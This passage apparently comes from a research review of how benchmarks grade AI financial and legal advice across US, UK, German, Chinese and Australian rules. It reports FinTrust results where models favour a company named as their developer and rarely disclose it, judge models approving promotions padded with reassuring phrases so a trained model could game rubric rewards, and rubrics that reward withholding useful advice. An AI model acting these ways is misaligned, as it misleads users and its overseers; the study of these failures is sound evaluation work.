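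Ross and Lo fitted statistical models that predicted the allocations from the clients' characteristics, and measured how much each characteristic contributed to the prediction. For the share of money that GPT-4o put into stocks, the client's stated risk tolerance carried 88.2% of the weight. Ross and Lo call this "heuristic collapse", meaning that a decision that should depend on many facts comes to depend on one or two. They measure it with an index of concentration:

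FC = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₖ²

Each s is one characteristic's share of the total weight, so an FC of 1 means that a single characteristic has all the weight. GPT-4o's stock allocations had an FC of 0.780, of which risk tolerance alone contributed 0.882² = 0.778. GPT-5.4's weight was less concentrated, with risk tolerance at 55.3%. Requiring the models to search the web reduced GPT-4o's concentration for cash holdings by 65% but raised it for stocks by 16%. It also led the GPT-5.4 models to give different clients more similar portfolios.

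A cautious client should usually hold fewer stocks than an aggressive one, so a heavy weight on risk tolerance is not in itself a breach. The percentages also depend on how widely Ross and Lo varied each characteristic. The small effect of income is more worrying, because a client who says they are comfortable with risk may still be unable to afford a loss. Suitability rules generally require an adviser to consider both risk tolerance and the ability to bear losses.

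Ross and Lo assume American law and use "suitability" and "fiduciary" almost interchangeably, although the two duties apply differently to the fund switch. Their product list includes a health savings account and a 529 plan, a tax-favored account for education costs. For all four models, having an education goal was the strongest predictor of how much they allocated to these accounts. This is a sensible response to the client's circumstances only if the client pays US tax.

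Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Same Person, Different Advice*, examined how reliable stated risk tolerance is. They used a US survey in which the same households answered the same question about risk in 2007 and 2009, and 41% changed their answer. In October 2026 the researchers gave seven models the profiles of 800 of these households twice, changing only that answer.

The recommended share of stocks moved by 10 to 16 percentage points on average, and by 24 to 35 points for households whose answer had changed. Repeating an identical prompt moved it by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. Some of this movement is reasonable, because people's attitudes do change, especially across a financial crisis. To estimate how much, Bakshi and colleagues used a standard formula for discounting an unreliable measurement:

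λ = (ρ − R²) / (1 − R²)

Here ρ, the correlation between a household's two answers, is 0.47, and R², the share of the variation in answers that age, wealth and other stable facts predict, is 0.21. The result is 0.33, so an adviser should treat a change in the answer as evidence of a change in attitude about a third as large. By that standard, the models overreacted by a factor of 2.4 to 3.3. The estimate assumes, among other things, that most of the change between the two answers was noise. If the answers were much more reliable than the survey suggests, with ρ at 0.8, Claude Sonnet 5.5 would be close to the benchmark, but the other six models would still overreact.

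In one of their side tests, covering 100 households, the models were told that they were fiduciaries who had to act in the client's best interest. The average swing went from 11.8 to 13.4 points for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and from 16.6 to 15.6 for GPT-6.1 Sol, and the changes for the other models were similarly small. Naming the duty evidently did little to make the advice steadier. The test did not involve fees or conflicts of interest, where the word "fiduciary" might have more effect.

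Warning the models that the risk answer was unreliable made most of them steadier, but it also raised the average recommended stock share from 4% to 22% for clients who had said they would take no financial risk. Asking the client worked much better. In a scripted exchange, the adviser asked about a one-level difference between the client's latest answer and an earlier one. When the client said the new answer was a mistake, the unwanted movement in the advice fell from 33.5 points to 1.9. The models still responded fully to the change when the client confirmed it. Real clients' replies would be less tidy than the scripted ones.

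Bakshi and colleagues cite EU and American suitability guidance but do not claim that either already requires this kind of consistency. Most of their profiles are American and all the prompts are in English, but the average movement was similar (11 to 18 points) when they used 171 participants from a study in Basel and Berlin. A criterion such as "asks the client about an answer that conflicts with an earlier one" would suit all the regimes in the table.

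### Whether models disclose conflicts and meet compliance rules

The duties differ more on conflicts of interest, and so do the benchmarks. Each test in *FinTrust* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) pairs a company whose share price rose with one whose price fell. The model is told that one of them developed it, then asked which is the better investment. Most of the eleven models were more likely to recommend the weaker company when told it was their developer.

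The models rarely disclosed the connection, at rates ranging from 0.46% for Fin-R1, a small finance model, to 14.10% for DianJin-R1, another finance model. Telling models to be transparent made them even less likely to choose the better company. All the models date from 2025 or earlier. For some of them, the researchers looked for disclosure in the model's reasoning, which a client might never see, so the rates don't reliably measure what clients would learn.

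Hu and colleagues describe disclosure as a legal requirement of fiduciary duty without naming a country, whereas TRIDENT specifies whose professional codes it uses. The omission matters because the legal effect of disclosure varies by jurisdiction. Under the Advisers Act, disclosure can cure a conflict if the client consents. In Massachusetts, it is only the first step. A model that always disclosed its connection but still recommended the weaker company would get a perfect disclosure rate while breaching either duty.

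*SHIJIANBENCH* (Gong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests investment advice in a simulation of the Chinese fund market from 2021 to 2026. Models advise 27 types of simulated investors, whose behavior the researchers calibrated on data from 7,199 real users. A compliance gate sets a model's total score to zero if the model crosses any of five red lines: promising guaranteed returns, pushing unsuitable risks, inventing facts, using manipulative marketing, and either asking for passwords or bypassing safety checks.

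All five language models and all three rule-based advisers passed the gate, so the gate did not help rank them. The final scores were close, at 63.01 for DeepSeek V4, 62.68 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 61.09 for the best rule-based adviser. The gate covers hidden promotion but has no rule on cost. The adviser in the fund-switch example disclosed the firm's interest and promised nothing false, so that answer would probably pass, even though it could cost the client 75,269.

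The total score is a more serious problem because it combines outcomes for the investor, the quality of the advice, and the adviser's "business value" to the platform. The published component scores fit weights of 70% for investor outcomes, 10% for advice quality and 20% for business value. The total may fairly describe what a fund platform wants to know about an adviser, but using it as a reward would train a model partly to benefit the firm, which is hard to reconcile with a rule like the one in Massachusetts. Gong and colleagues note that anyone who uses the method in a new market would have to adapt the compliance rules. Such users would probably have to reconsider the business score too.

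### Whether a rubric based on the strictest duty is safe everywhere

Some developers might reasonably conclude that these differences matter little and that one rubric, written to the strictest duty, could serve every country. All the duties require advisers to know the client, recommend only what fits, and be honest about conflicts. An adviser who meets a strict standard normally meets a looser one too, and no regulator punishes a broker for mentioning a cheaper fund.

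American regulation offers some support for this. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 23-20* explains that both brokers and investment advisers may recommend only what they reasonably believe to be in a retail investor's best interest. Strictness also has less downside for a model than for a broker, because a model normally earns no commission. The argument is mostly right for criteria about what the adviser does. Criteria such as "shows the extra cost in money over the client's time horizon" and "discloses any payment the adviser receives" would improve advice in Ohio, Munich or Sydney, whether or not local law requires them.

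The first difficulty is that no single duty is strictest on every point. Massachusetts is stricter than the Advisers Act on conflicts of interest but usually does not require a broker to monitor the account. The Advisers Act requires monitoring in an ongoing relationship but allows commissions that the UK bans. A developer who wanted the strictest rule on every point would have to combine rules from different jurisdictions. The resulting rubric would describe a duty that no adviser owes, and no regulator or court could settle a dispute about what it meant.

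Strict criteria can also be false. The criterion "states that an adviser may not accept a commission from the fund's provider" is right in the UK, right only for independent advisers in Germany, and wrong in the United States. A user in Texas who received that answer might accuse a broker of breaking the law over an ordinary, disclosed commission. Simplified versions of a strict duty can be wrong even in the country they come from. For example, the SEC says that choosing on price alone breaches the fiduciary duty, so a criterion that awards points for "recommends the cheapest fund" misstates that duty.

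Only about 9% of UK adults had received regulated financial advice in the previous year, according to a 2024 survey by the Financial Conduct Authority. Since April 2026 the regulator has allowed authorized firms to offer "targeted support", in which they suggest an option designed for a group of people in similar circumstances without fully assessing each person. A rubric that required a complete financial profile before any suggestion would penalize a model for giving this kind of help, which the British rules now encourage. In some countries, the more a model tailors its answer to the user, the more likely the answer is to count as regulated advice.

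Australia has faced the same trade-off. A government-commissioned review found in 2022 that the rules made advice too expensive for many people. It recommended a simpler duty to give "good advice", so that banks and pension funds could answer straightforward questions. For professional advisers, it recommended a best-interests duty without the list of steps. Draft legislation from 2025 would let pension funds send prompts to groups of members.

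The evidence that strict duties reduce access is mixed, however. In "Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice", Vivek Bhattacharya, Gastón Illanes and Manisha Padi compared annuity sales in American states where courts do and do not treat brokers as fiduciaries. They found that the duty raised clients' risk-adjusted returns by a quarter of a percentage point, at least partly because it prevented bad advice and not only because it raised compliance costs. Annuity buyers already have savings to invest, so the result is weaker evidence about people who cannot afford an adviser at all.

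Compliance costs also differ for a model because an adviser's time is expensive, while a chatbot can ask another question for almost nothing. Bakshi and colleagues found that a single well-chosen question removed nearly all the unwanted change in the advice. Extra questions burden the user instead. Someone with 500 in savings and an expensive credit card debt needs to hear that paying off the debt usually comes first, and may give up if the model asks for their tax status and investment experience before answering. A better criterion than "obtains the client's full financial profile" would be "asks for the facts that could change the recommendation".

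## When giving advice is itself regulated

A neighbor who charges a tenant for advice on recovering a deposit may be committing a crime in California but needs no license in England. Jurisdictions differ on who may give advice as well as on what good advice contains, so a criterion that rewards a firm recommendation, a disclaimer or a referral to a lawyer may depend on one jurisdiction's licensing rules.

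### Legal advice in the United States, England and Germany

American states generally allow only licensed lawyers to practice law, but they define the practice of law differently. Section 6125 of California's Business and Professions Code limits it to active members of the State Bar, and section 6126 makes a violation punishable by up to a year in jail. California courts count legal advice as practicing law even when there is no lawsuit. Section 81.101 of the Texas Government Code defines the practice of law to include advice that requires legal skill or knowledge, and gives wills and contracts as examples.

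Texas exempts software from its ban on unlicensed law practice if the software states clearly and conspicuously that it is "not a substitute for the advice of an attorney". The legislature added this exemption within months of a 1999 federal ruling that Quicken Family Lawyer, a program that asked users questions and filled in legal forms, amounted to practicing law without a license. A criterion that rewards the disclaimer therefore reflects a legal condition in Texas. However, lawmakers were thinking of forms, and a court might not extend the exemption to a chatbot that analyzes one user's dispute.

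In England, by contrast, section 12 of the Legal Services Act 2007 reserves only six activities for authorized people: appearing in court for others, conducting litigation, preparing certain property documents, probate work, notarial work and administering oaths. The list doesn't include legal advice or will writing, although separate laws restrict advice in a few fields, such as immigration. In 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority authorized Garfield.Law, a firm that uses AI to recover small debts through the courts. A company that only explained debt law to its customers would not have needed that approval.

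Germany's Legal Services Act (*Rechtsdienstleistungsgesetz*) is closer to the American approach. Section 2 defines a legal service as any activity in another person's specific affairs that requires a legal examination of the individual case. Section 3 prohibits such services out of court unless a statute permits them. Even free advice must come from a qualified lawyer or someone working under a lawyer's guidance, unless it is given only to family and friends.

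In 2021 Germany's Federal Court of Justice allowed Smartlaw, a website that assembles contracts from standard clauses based on the user's answers. The court compared it to a book of forms and reasoned that users do not expect it to examine their own legal position. That reasoning is harder to apply to a chatbot when a tenant describes a dispute and asks who is right.

| Service for someone else | Texas | England | Germany |
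|---|---|---|---|
| Saying whether a landlord must return a deposit | Lawyers; perhaps software with the disclaimer | Anyone | Lawyers and others the law permits, such as tenants' associations advising members |
| Drafting an ordinary contract | Lawyers, or software with the disclaimer | Anyone | Lawyers, or a generator that combines standard clauses |
| Conducting a lawsuit | Lawyers | Authorized or exempt people | Mostly lawyers |

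### What "unauthorized practice" means for a user in England

PRBench's "Risk & Ethical Disclosure" category requires answers to respect "boundaries on unauthorized practice of law", but Akyürek and colleagues do not say which jurisdiction's boundaries apply. Because this wording is part of the category's definition, its effect on a score depends on how each rubric writer turns it into a criterion.

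Suppose a tenant in Leeds asks a model whether the landlord must return a deposit and wants a letter demanding it. An American lawyer writing the rubric might include the criterion "does not tell the user whether the landlord broke the law, and recommends consulting an attorney". This criterion would penalize help that anyone in England may lawfully give, and reward sending the tenant to a professional whose fee could exceed the deposit.

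Applying English law to the category creates the opposite problem. Explaining the tenant's rights and drafting a letter are not reserved activities, so practically every answer would meet a criterion such as "does not carry on a reserved legal activity", and training would gain nothing from it.

A criterion that penalizes answers presented as coming from a licensed lawyer is one part of the category that would be right in all three countries, since each prohibits people from posing as lawyers.

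PRBench's results suggest that careful disclosure and legal accuracy are separate skills. Grok-4 Fast Reasoning led the disclosure category by a large margin, with Mistral Medium second, while GPT-5 led in legal accuracy. The same rubrics can also include "Practical Utility" criteria, which call for concrete guidance, so for a non-lawyer's question one criterion may reward a definite next step while another rewards holding back. In about half the legal tasks the user is a lawyer, so a referral to a lawyer is useless.

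### Guidance, targeted support and advice in Britain

British financial regulation depends on the activity, regardless of the technology or type of company. The activities that require authorization from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) make up its "regulatory perimeter". Suppose a saver with £30,000 in the bank asks whether to invest some of it.

| Kind of help | What the saver might hear | Who may give it |
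|---|---|---|
| Guidance | Shares have usually beaten cash over long periods but can fall sharply | Anyone |
| Targeted support | People with this much cash and no expensive debt could consider this ready-made fund | Authorized firms with permission |
| Regulated advice | Given your age, income and plans, put £15,000 in this fund | Authorized advisers |

*The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) examined how well these distinctions work for AI. The FCA's board had asked Sheldon Mills, an executive director, to study AI's long-term effects on retail finance. Mills found the overall framework sound but expected it to come under strain as people hand more decisions to AI. The review describes five levels of autonomy, from a tool a person operates to an agent that acts continuously within limits. The boundary between advice and guidance is clear at the first two levels. At the third, where the AI recommends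 and the person decides, personalized recommendations may start to resemble regulated advice without being subject to the rules.

Regulated firms told the review that they could not offer the kind of personal support that unregulated chatbots can. A licensed bank's targeted support has to suit a group of similar customers, while a general-purpose chatbot can use everything a saver tells it.

Mills recommended that within three to six months the FCA review the use of general-purpose models outside the perimeter. The FCA could then change its guidance, ask the government to move the perimeter, or leave things as they are. One legal question for the review is when a general-purpose tool gives advice "by way of business", a condition for needing authorization.

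### The FCA's position and a lawyer's objection

The FCA's published position is that general-purpose chatbots do not provide regulated advice. But in its *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities*, 44% of the young investors surveyed wrongly believed that AI-generated financial information is regulated, and 32% wrongly expected compensation if it went wrong.

Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, addressed the subject again in an October 2026 speech, *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* (2026). She said the boundary between regulated and unregulated advice from AI tools was becoming blurred, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA* (2026). The FCA's answer was "not simply to expand our remit, but to make the existing boundary clear". She also asked providers for "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers", according to EconoTimes'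 *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026). The FCA thinks a tool built specifically to give financial advice would probably fall inside the regulatory perimeter.

The saver could therefore get the same sentence, "put £15,000 in this fund", from two products but be protected with only one of them. A judge model given only the answer cannot distinguish the two cases.

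Gareth Fatchett, a financial-services solicitor, disputes the FCA's conclusion. In *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?* (2026), he argues that it "deserves serious scrutiny" and says he tested it by asking several widely available models for specific financial advice.

The legislation partly supports this objection. Under Article 53 of the Regulated Activities Order, advice on the merits of buying or selling a particular investment is generally a regulated activity. A narrower test, which requires a personal recommendation, applies to firms that are already authorized. An unauthorized company could therefore give regulated advice by saying that a named fund is a good buy, even without considering the user's circumstances.

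The provider of a general-purpose tool can argue that it is not in the business of advising on investments. A foreign provider might also rely on an exclusion for some advice given from abroad. These arguments seem stronger for a chatbot that occasionally discusses a fund than for one whose owner earns a fee when the user buys the fund. Mills also expected referral fees and paid placement to blur the boundary.

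Sara Woodroffe, the FCA's head of consumer investments, said the regulator would not advocate legislative change on AI, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026). Mills had recommended that it seek additional powers in the longer term. For now, the firms it regulates and their senior managers remain answerable when they use AI agents, according to a reminder reported in Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026).

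### When software is an investment adviser in the United States

The Investment Advisers Act applies to anyone in the business of advising others about securities for compensation. It does not exempt software, and the SEC registers firms whose recommendations come almost entirely from algorithms. SEC staff confirmed in 2017 that these "robo-advisers" have the same fiduciary obligations as other registered advisers.

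General-purpose chatbots are a harder case. Under staff guidance from 1987, a person is in the business of giving advice if they give specific advice about securities on more than rare, isolated occasions. A popular chatbot could easily pass that threshold. Its provider could argue that subscribers pay for a general tool rather than investment advice, although the same guidance defines compensation broadly.

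The Act also excludes publishers of genuine newspapers and financial publications. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court applied that exclusion to investment newsletters because they gave every subscriber the same impersonal advice. A chatbot that asks about the user's age, debts and plans is less like a newsletter, so criteria that reward tailored answers could weaken the provider's claim to be a publisher.

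The Advisers Act covers only advice about securities, so advice to pay off a credit card falls outside it. In Britain, advising a borrower on how to clear a particular credit card debt may count as debt counseling, which is a separate regulated activity. A criterion that rewards "pay off the card first" may therefore reward advice that requires a license in Britain but not under the Advisers Act.

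### Whether judge models can apply a broad standard

British financial rules often state a principle instead of a checklist. For example, promotions must be "fair, clear and not misleading", and an advertisement can contain every required warning and still mislead. *A Four-Axis Trustworthiness Benchmark for LLM-as-Judge in Principle-Based Regulation* (Sarkar, 2026) tested whether a judge model could apply that principle and the Consumer Duty's requirement to deliver good outcomes.

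The benchmark, Principle-Bench, has 168 scenarios about promoting cryptoassets: 100 originals, 30 paraphrases, 28 promotions that break the rules but contain added phrases meant to make them look compliant, and 10 borderline cases. An open model, gpt-oss-120b, wrote the scenarios from Sarkar's summaries of FCA material and was also the main judge.

| Share of correct verdicts | "Fair, clear and not misleading" | Consumer Duty |
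|---|---|---|
| Original scenarios | 96% | 74% |
| Scenarios with added phrases | 92% | 27% |

The phrases added to the Consumer Duty scenarios were short statements of fact, such as "Client can absorb a total loss". The judge often treated them as evidence of compliance and approved the promotion. If a developer used such a judge for rubric rewards, a model could learn to add reassuring sentences without improving its advice.

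The size of the effect is uncertain. With 28 altered scenarios, the percentages are consistent with about 4 correct verdicts out of 15 for the Consumer Duty and 12 out of 13 for the other principle. Sarkar alone decided which verdicts were correct. Some of the mistakes are debatable, because a client's ability to absorb a loss is relevant to whether an investment is suitable. A judge that cannot check a statement might also reasonably accept it.

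A second judge, Kimi K2.6, often disagreed with the first on the altered Consumer Duty scenarios. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.16, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Even on the original scenarios, it was only 0.49. Sarkar concludes that the weakness is in the model and not the scenarios, but disagreement alone does not establish that, since ambiguous scenarios could also divide two judges.

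Judge models do better with narrower criteria. In a test on 101 PRBench tasks, Akyürek and colleagues measured agreement of 0.60 between their judge model and experts, about the same as the 0.59 between two experts. The tasks and models differ, so the comparison is rough, but it supports breaking a principle into specific criteria. But specific criteria are more likely to depend on local rules. Britain, for example, bans refer-a-friend bonuses in cryptoasset promotions, and a criterion that penalizes them would be wrong where they are legal.

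### Professional, information service or helper

Rubric writers still have to decide which role to grade a model in. Suppose a user in Britain owes £3,000 on a credit card at 24% interest and has £5,000 in savings earning 4%. Paying off the card would save about £3,000 × (0.24 − 0.04) = £600 a year. The table gives invented criteria for three possible roles.

| Criterion | Licensed professional | Information service | What helps the user |
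|---|---|---|---|
| Asks whether the user will need the savings soon | +10 | – | +5 |
| Recommends paying off the card | +10 | −10 | +10 |
| Shows the saving of about £600 a year | +5 | +5 | +5 |
| States that the answer is not regulated advice | – | +10 | – |
| **Score of a direct answer** (recommends paying, shows the saving) | 0.60 | −0.33 | 0.75 |
| **Score of a cautious answer** (shows the saving, gives the disclaimer) | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

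One advantage of grading the model as a professional is that the standard already exists. Professions have learned, often from complaints and lawsuits, which questions to ask and which mistakes cause harm. Many users already treat chatbots as advisers, so it seems odd to hold their answers to a lower standard. Regulated firms also have a commercial reason to want chatbots held to similar standards. The trade body UKCFA argues in *AI and retail investment* that harm will increase if regulation makes the safe route harder to use than the risky one.

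But licensing gives clients protections that a rubric can't. A British adviser's client can generally take a complaint to the Financial Ombudsman Service. EconoTimes reports that in an April 2026 survey of 5,026 consumers, only 40% recognized that they would have no formal recourse after using a general-purpose AI tool for advice on investment options. Training a chatbot to sound more like an adviser could make that misunderstanding worse.

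Grading the model as an information service reflects its status more accurately, reduces the provider's legal risk, and suits places where individual advice requires a license. But users who cannot afford a professional then receive general facts when they need a decision. A disclaimer may also fail to protect the provider, because outside special rules like the one in Texas, labeling advice as information does not necessarily change how the law treats it.

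Advice exists to improve people's decisions, which is the case for grading by what helps the user. In this example, a user who keeps the debt because the model would not recommend anything loses £50 a month. Critics can fairly ask who decides what helps, since users may prefer a confident answer to a correct one. In the FCA survey, 38% of the young investors thought it was fine to base an investment decision solely on AI output. Greg Davies of Oxford Risk, a behavioral-finance company, warns in International Adviser's *Industry welcomes proposed changes to regulatory perimeters in Mills Review* that giving everyone a "plausible-sounding chatbot" will not close the advice gap.

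The user's benefit is probably the best main standard for grading answers, as long as professionals help define it and the criteria reward more than confidence. Professionals' experience supports asking about a user's savings before recommending anything, whether or not the model needs a license. A disclaimer should earn points when it tells users something they need to know, such as that they cannot take a complaint to the ombudsman. Providers must comply where the law forbids a recommendation, but penalizing every recommendation would make answers worse for users in places where the recommendation is lawful.

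## Which country's law models apply when the user names none

People often leave out where they live when they ask a legal or financial question. A tenant who asks how long a landlord can keep a deposit may get a wrong answer because the model hasn't learned the local rule. The model may also have learned the local rule but apply another country's instead. In an answer covering several places, it may attach a rule to the wrong one. Researchers have to test for these errors separately, because a model that does well on questions about California law might still apply it to a tenant in Sydney.

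### Knowing the rule when the question names the place

In *Place Matters*, Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025) compared models' knowledge of the law in Los Angeles, London and Sydney. They took 100 problems about housing, work, family, crime and traffic from a Reddit legal-advice forum and removed any sign of where each one arose. They then named each city in turn for every problem and asked three models from late 2024 to answer, cite a law and summarize it. They collected ten responses each time and kept the most common one. Lawyers then compared the 900 summaries with the laws cited.

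The summaries contained an error in 45% of cases for Los Angeles, 55% for London and 61% for Sydney. They contained a major error in 24%, 37% and 46% of cases, respectively. The lawyers applied a strict standard. When one model correctly said that a Californian landlord has 21 days to return a deposit, they marked a minor error because it cited the wrong subsection.

The Sydney results suggest that models know less about smaller jurisdictions. Errors appeared in 39% of the summaries of Australia's national employment statute and in all 32 summaries of the New South Wales tenancy statute. The forum's users are largely American, so the problems may also fit American law better than English or Australian law.

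These models are two years old, so their error rates are a poor guide to current ones. Yang and colleagues tested newer models on multiple-choice questions that name the jurisdiction. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 98.7% on Chinese law, 98.7% on California law and 97.4% on German law. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 96.1%, 85.7% and 72.7% respectively. The best models now perform nearly equally well across jurisdictions on this kind of question, but others do not. Choosing the right option is also easier than recalling a rule and its source.

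### Which country models assume in English and Chinese

Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, directly tested which jurisdiction chatbots choose. They wrote 60 short prompts on subjects such as income tax, dismissal, pensions and patients' rights, without naming a country, agency or statute. A typical prompt is "Unemployment insurance and its coverage". A bilingual researcher prepared each prompt in English and Chinese.

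Four of the seven models came from American developers (GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B) and three from Chinese ones (DeepSeek-Chat, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B). Each model answered all 60 prompts in both languages under three conditions. The researchers either added no instruction, told the model to be helpful, direct and concise, or told it to "give only one answer". This produced 2,520 answers, and one annotator labeled each by the country or region whose rules it mainly used.

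The table pools the results for all seven models.

| Instruction | Language | US | China | Another place | Several places | No particular place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | English | 23.6% | 3.6% | 1.2% | 46.2% | 25.5% |
| None | Chinese | 1.0% | 51.0% | 0.2% | 12.4% | 35.5% |
| Be helpful | English | 25.2% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 28.1% | 45.2% |
| Be helpful | Chinese | 1.4% | 45.2% | 0.2% | 9.5% | 43.6% |
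| Give one answer | English | 74.5% | 0.7% | 16.0% | 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Give one answer | Chinese | 2.4% | 53.3% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 42.9% |

In English, models usually avoided choosing a country unless the researchers pressed them for a single answer. When they were pressed, the share of answers based on American rules roughly tripled. In Chinese, about half the answers used China's rules, whatever the instruction.

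The language of the prompt mattered more than where the developer is based. Under every instruction, all seven models used American rules more often in English and China's rules more often in Chinese. When told to give one answer in English, the Chinese-built models used American rules 81.1% of the time, compared with 69.6% for the American-built ones. The size of the effect varied considerably by model. Across the three conditions, Gemini 3 Flash used American rules for 53.9% of English prompts and GPT-5.4 for 25.0%.

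Defaulting to one country's law can be reasonable, since most people who write in Chinese live in China and asking for the user's location before every answer would be tiresome. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not officially offer their chatbots in mainland China, so their Chinese-language users are more likely than other Chinese speakers to live elsewhere. The American-built models still used China's rules for 42.9% of Chinese prompts when given no instruction and 58.8% when told to give one answer. A Chinese-speaking shop owner in Toronto who asked about sales tax could easily get the wrong country's rules.

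English has a similar problem. If 40% of the people who ask a tax question in English live in the United States, an answer that silently assumes American law is wrong for the other 60%. An answer that opens with "In the United States" is much less harmful because readers elsewhere can see that it doesn't apply to them. Wang and Suresh gave both kinds of answer the same label, so their figures measure how often models used a country's rules but not how often they misled readers.

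The prompts are a more serious limitation because they are noun phrases, not questions from someone with a problem. Real users often give clues to their country, such as a currency or the name of an agency. The Chinese prompts may contain their own clues. They are in simplified characters, which are standard in mainland China but not in Taiwan or Hong Kong. One uses *xingzheng fuyi* (administrative reconsideration), which is also the name of a procedure and a statute in mainland China. Some of the apparent effect of language could therefore come from script and vocabulary.

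Wang and Suresh do not claim that language alone causes the difference, because translation also changes the wording and companies may add hidden instructions to models accessed over the internet. The main annotator's labels seem reliable enough, since a second person agreed with 83.3% of the 150 they checked by labeling the same answers. Seven models are too few to measure the effect precisely. With no instruction, switching from English to Chinese raised the American-built models' use of China's rules by 42.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 17.1 to 65.0.

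The labels also identify only the country, so "US" covers both an answer about federal income tax and one about eviction in Texas. Nobody checked whether the rules in either answer were correct. The study is good evidence that prompt language and assumed country are correlated in these models, but it covers only two languages. Spanish, Arabic and French would be useful to test next because many countries share them.

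### How often real questions get American answers

*WILDSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) started with 3,077 questions that people had asked chatbots. Of these, 888 were about economics and finance, 247 were about law, and the rest covered subjects such as health, safety and religion. One criterion, applied by a judge model, is whether an answer avoids American defaults.

The judge first looks for a sign of the user's country, such as a US state, a tax form or Britain's National Health Service. If there is none, the answer fails if it presents American agencies, dollar amounts, licenses or legal concepts as if they applied everywhere. It passes if it clearly says the information is American or tells the user to check local rules. If the question indicates another country, the answer must use that country's framework.

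The model failed, for example, when asked "Do government agencies hire appraisal trainees?" It listed the Internal Revenue Service, the Department of Veterans Affairs and county assessors, and sent the user to the US government's jobs website.

The table shows the share of answers that failed. A factual question needs only a fact that a source can confirm, while an analytical one needs reasoning or judgment.

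| Model | Factual, no search | Factual, web search | Analytical, no search | Analytical, web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4.9% | 8.0% | 3.0% | 10.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 14.2% | 9.1% | 13.4% | 9.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.6% | 21.0% | 9.5% | 20.6% |

Web search reduced American defaults for Gemini, but the failure rate roughly doubled for Claude and rose for GPT-5.4. Ceron and colleagues tested only whether search lowered the rate, so their "not significant" result for Claude does not mean that search made no difference. The rate may have risen because an English search without a place name returns many American pages.

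These rates are lower than the roughly 24% of English prompts that got American rules in Wang and Suresh's test with no instruction, but the two results are compatible. Many questions about nutrition or relationships have the same answer everywhere, so an American default is unlikely there. Ceron and colleagues also count an American answer as a pass if it states its scope. The rate for legal and financial questions alone could be considerably higher, but they do not report this test's results by subject.

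The criterion is hard to apply. Two of the researchers labeled a sample of answers independently, and their agreement on American defaults, measured by Cohen's kappa, was only 0.28. It rose to 0.40 after they discussed their disagreements, compared with at least 0.79 for the other criteria. Another answer they failed illustrates the difficulty. When someone asked for the easiest way to make the most money, the model suggested selling things on Craigslist and delivering for DoorDash. Both companies are American, but people in other countries can also sell unwanted goods or do delivery work.

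The judge model matched the final human labels on 83% of the 31 examples for this criterion. The table's decimal places make the differences between models look more certain than they are, because there were so few examples and human agreement was so weak. The criterion also covers only American defaults, so an answer that applied English law to a user in Ireland without saying so would pass. All the questions were in English.

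### Keeping three legal systems apart

A model may need to handle several jurisdictions in one answer, as with the American in Berlin who owes tax in two countries. Yang and colleagues built their benchmark to test this. It covers 55 legal issues in contract, consumer, criminal, family and labor law, with seven versions of the facts for each, 385 in all. The 6,149 questions based on these facts cover Chinese, California and German law and come in three formats.

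In the first format, the question names one jurisdiction and the model picks the right conclusion. In the second, each option contains three conclusions, one per jurisdiction, and the model picks the right set. In the third, the model matches each jurisdiction to a conclusion from a list. The example of the teenager's online membership would fit this third format if the model had to say which jurisdiction lets the minor void the contract.

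| Model | One jurisdiction named | Right set of three | All three matched | Correct matches per failed matching question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 99.6% | 98.1% | 43.7% | 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.3% | 98.7% | 86.9% | 1.67 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0% | 99.1% | 40.5% | 0.19 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 97.8% | 99.6% | 71.8% | 1.72 |
| GLM-5.2 | 97.8% | 99.1% | 62.7% | 1.62 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.1% | 97.0% | 27.6% | 1.43 |

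Yang and colleagues conclude that models can have learned each jurisdiction's law and still fail to match their conclusions to the right jurisdiction. The first three columns seem to support this, but the filter used to select questions complicates the comparison.

They kept a question only if GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Pro all agreed on the answer and cited acceptable sources. At least two legally trained reviewers then checked it. The filter removes badly written questions, but also difficult ones on which the models disagreed. This selection partly explains the near-perfect scores in the first format, especially for newer models from the same developers.

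The matching questions went through the same filter, so the low scores in that format are surprising. GPT-5.6 failed 56.3% of questions that were kept only because its predecessor, GPT-5.5, agreed with two other models on the answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro did no better. It seems unlikely that both developers' newer models had lost this much legal knowledge.

The last column, calculated from the published scores, points to another explanation. GPT-5.6 matched the Chinese conclusion correctly in 47.6% of questions, the Californian one in 46.6% and the German one in 50.7%. That is 144.9 correct matches per 100 questions. The 43.7 fully correct questions account for 3 × 43.7 = 131.1 of them, which leaves 13.8 for the 56.3 failed questions:

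13.8 / 56.3 = 0.25 correct matches per failed question

Assuming the scores share a denominator, at least three-quarters of the questions GPT-5.6 failed therefore had no correct match. A model that confused Chinese law with German law would usually still get California right. We would expect no correct matches if the scoring program could not read the answer or the model misunderstood the required format. The low scores for GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro therefore probably reflect formatting problems more than legal mistakes.

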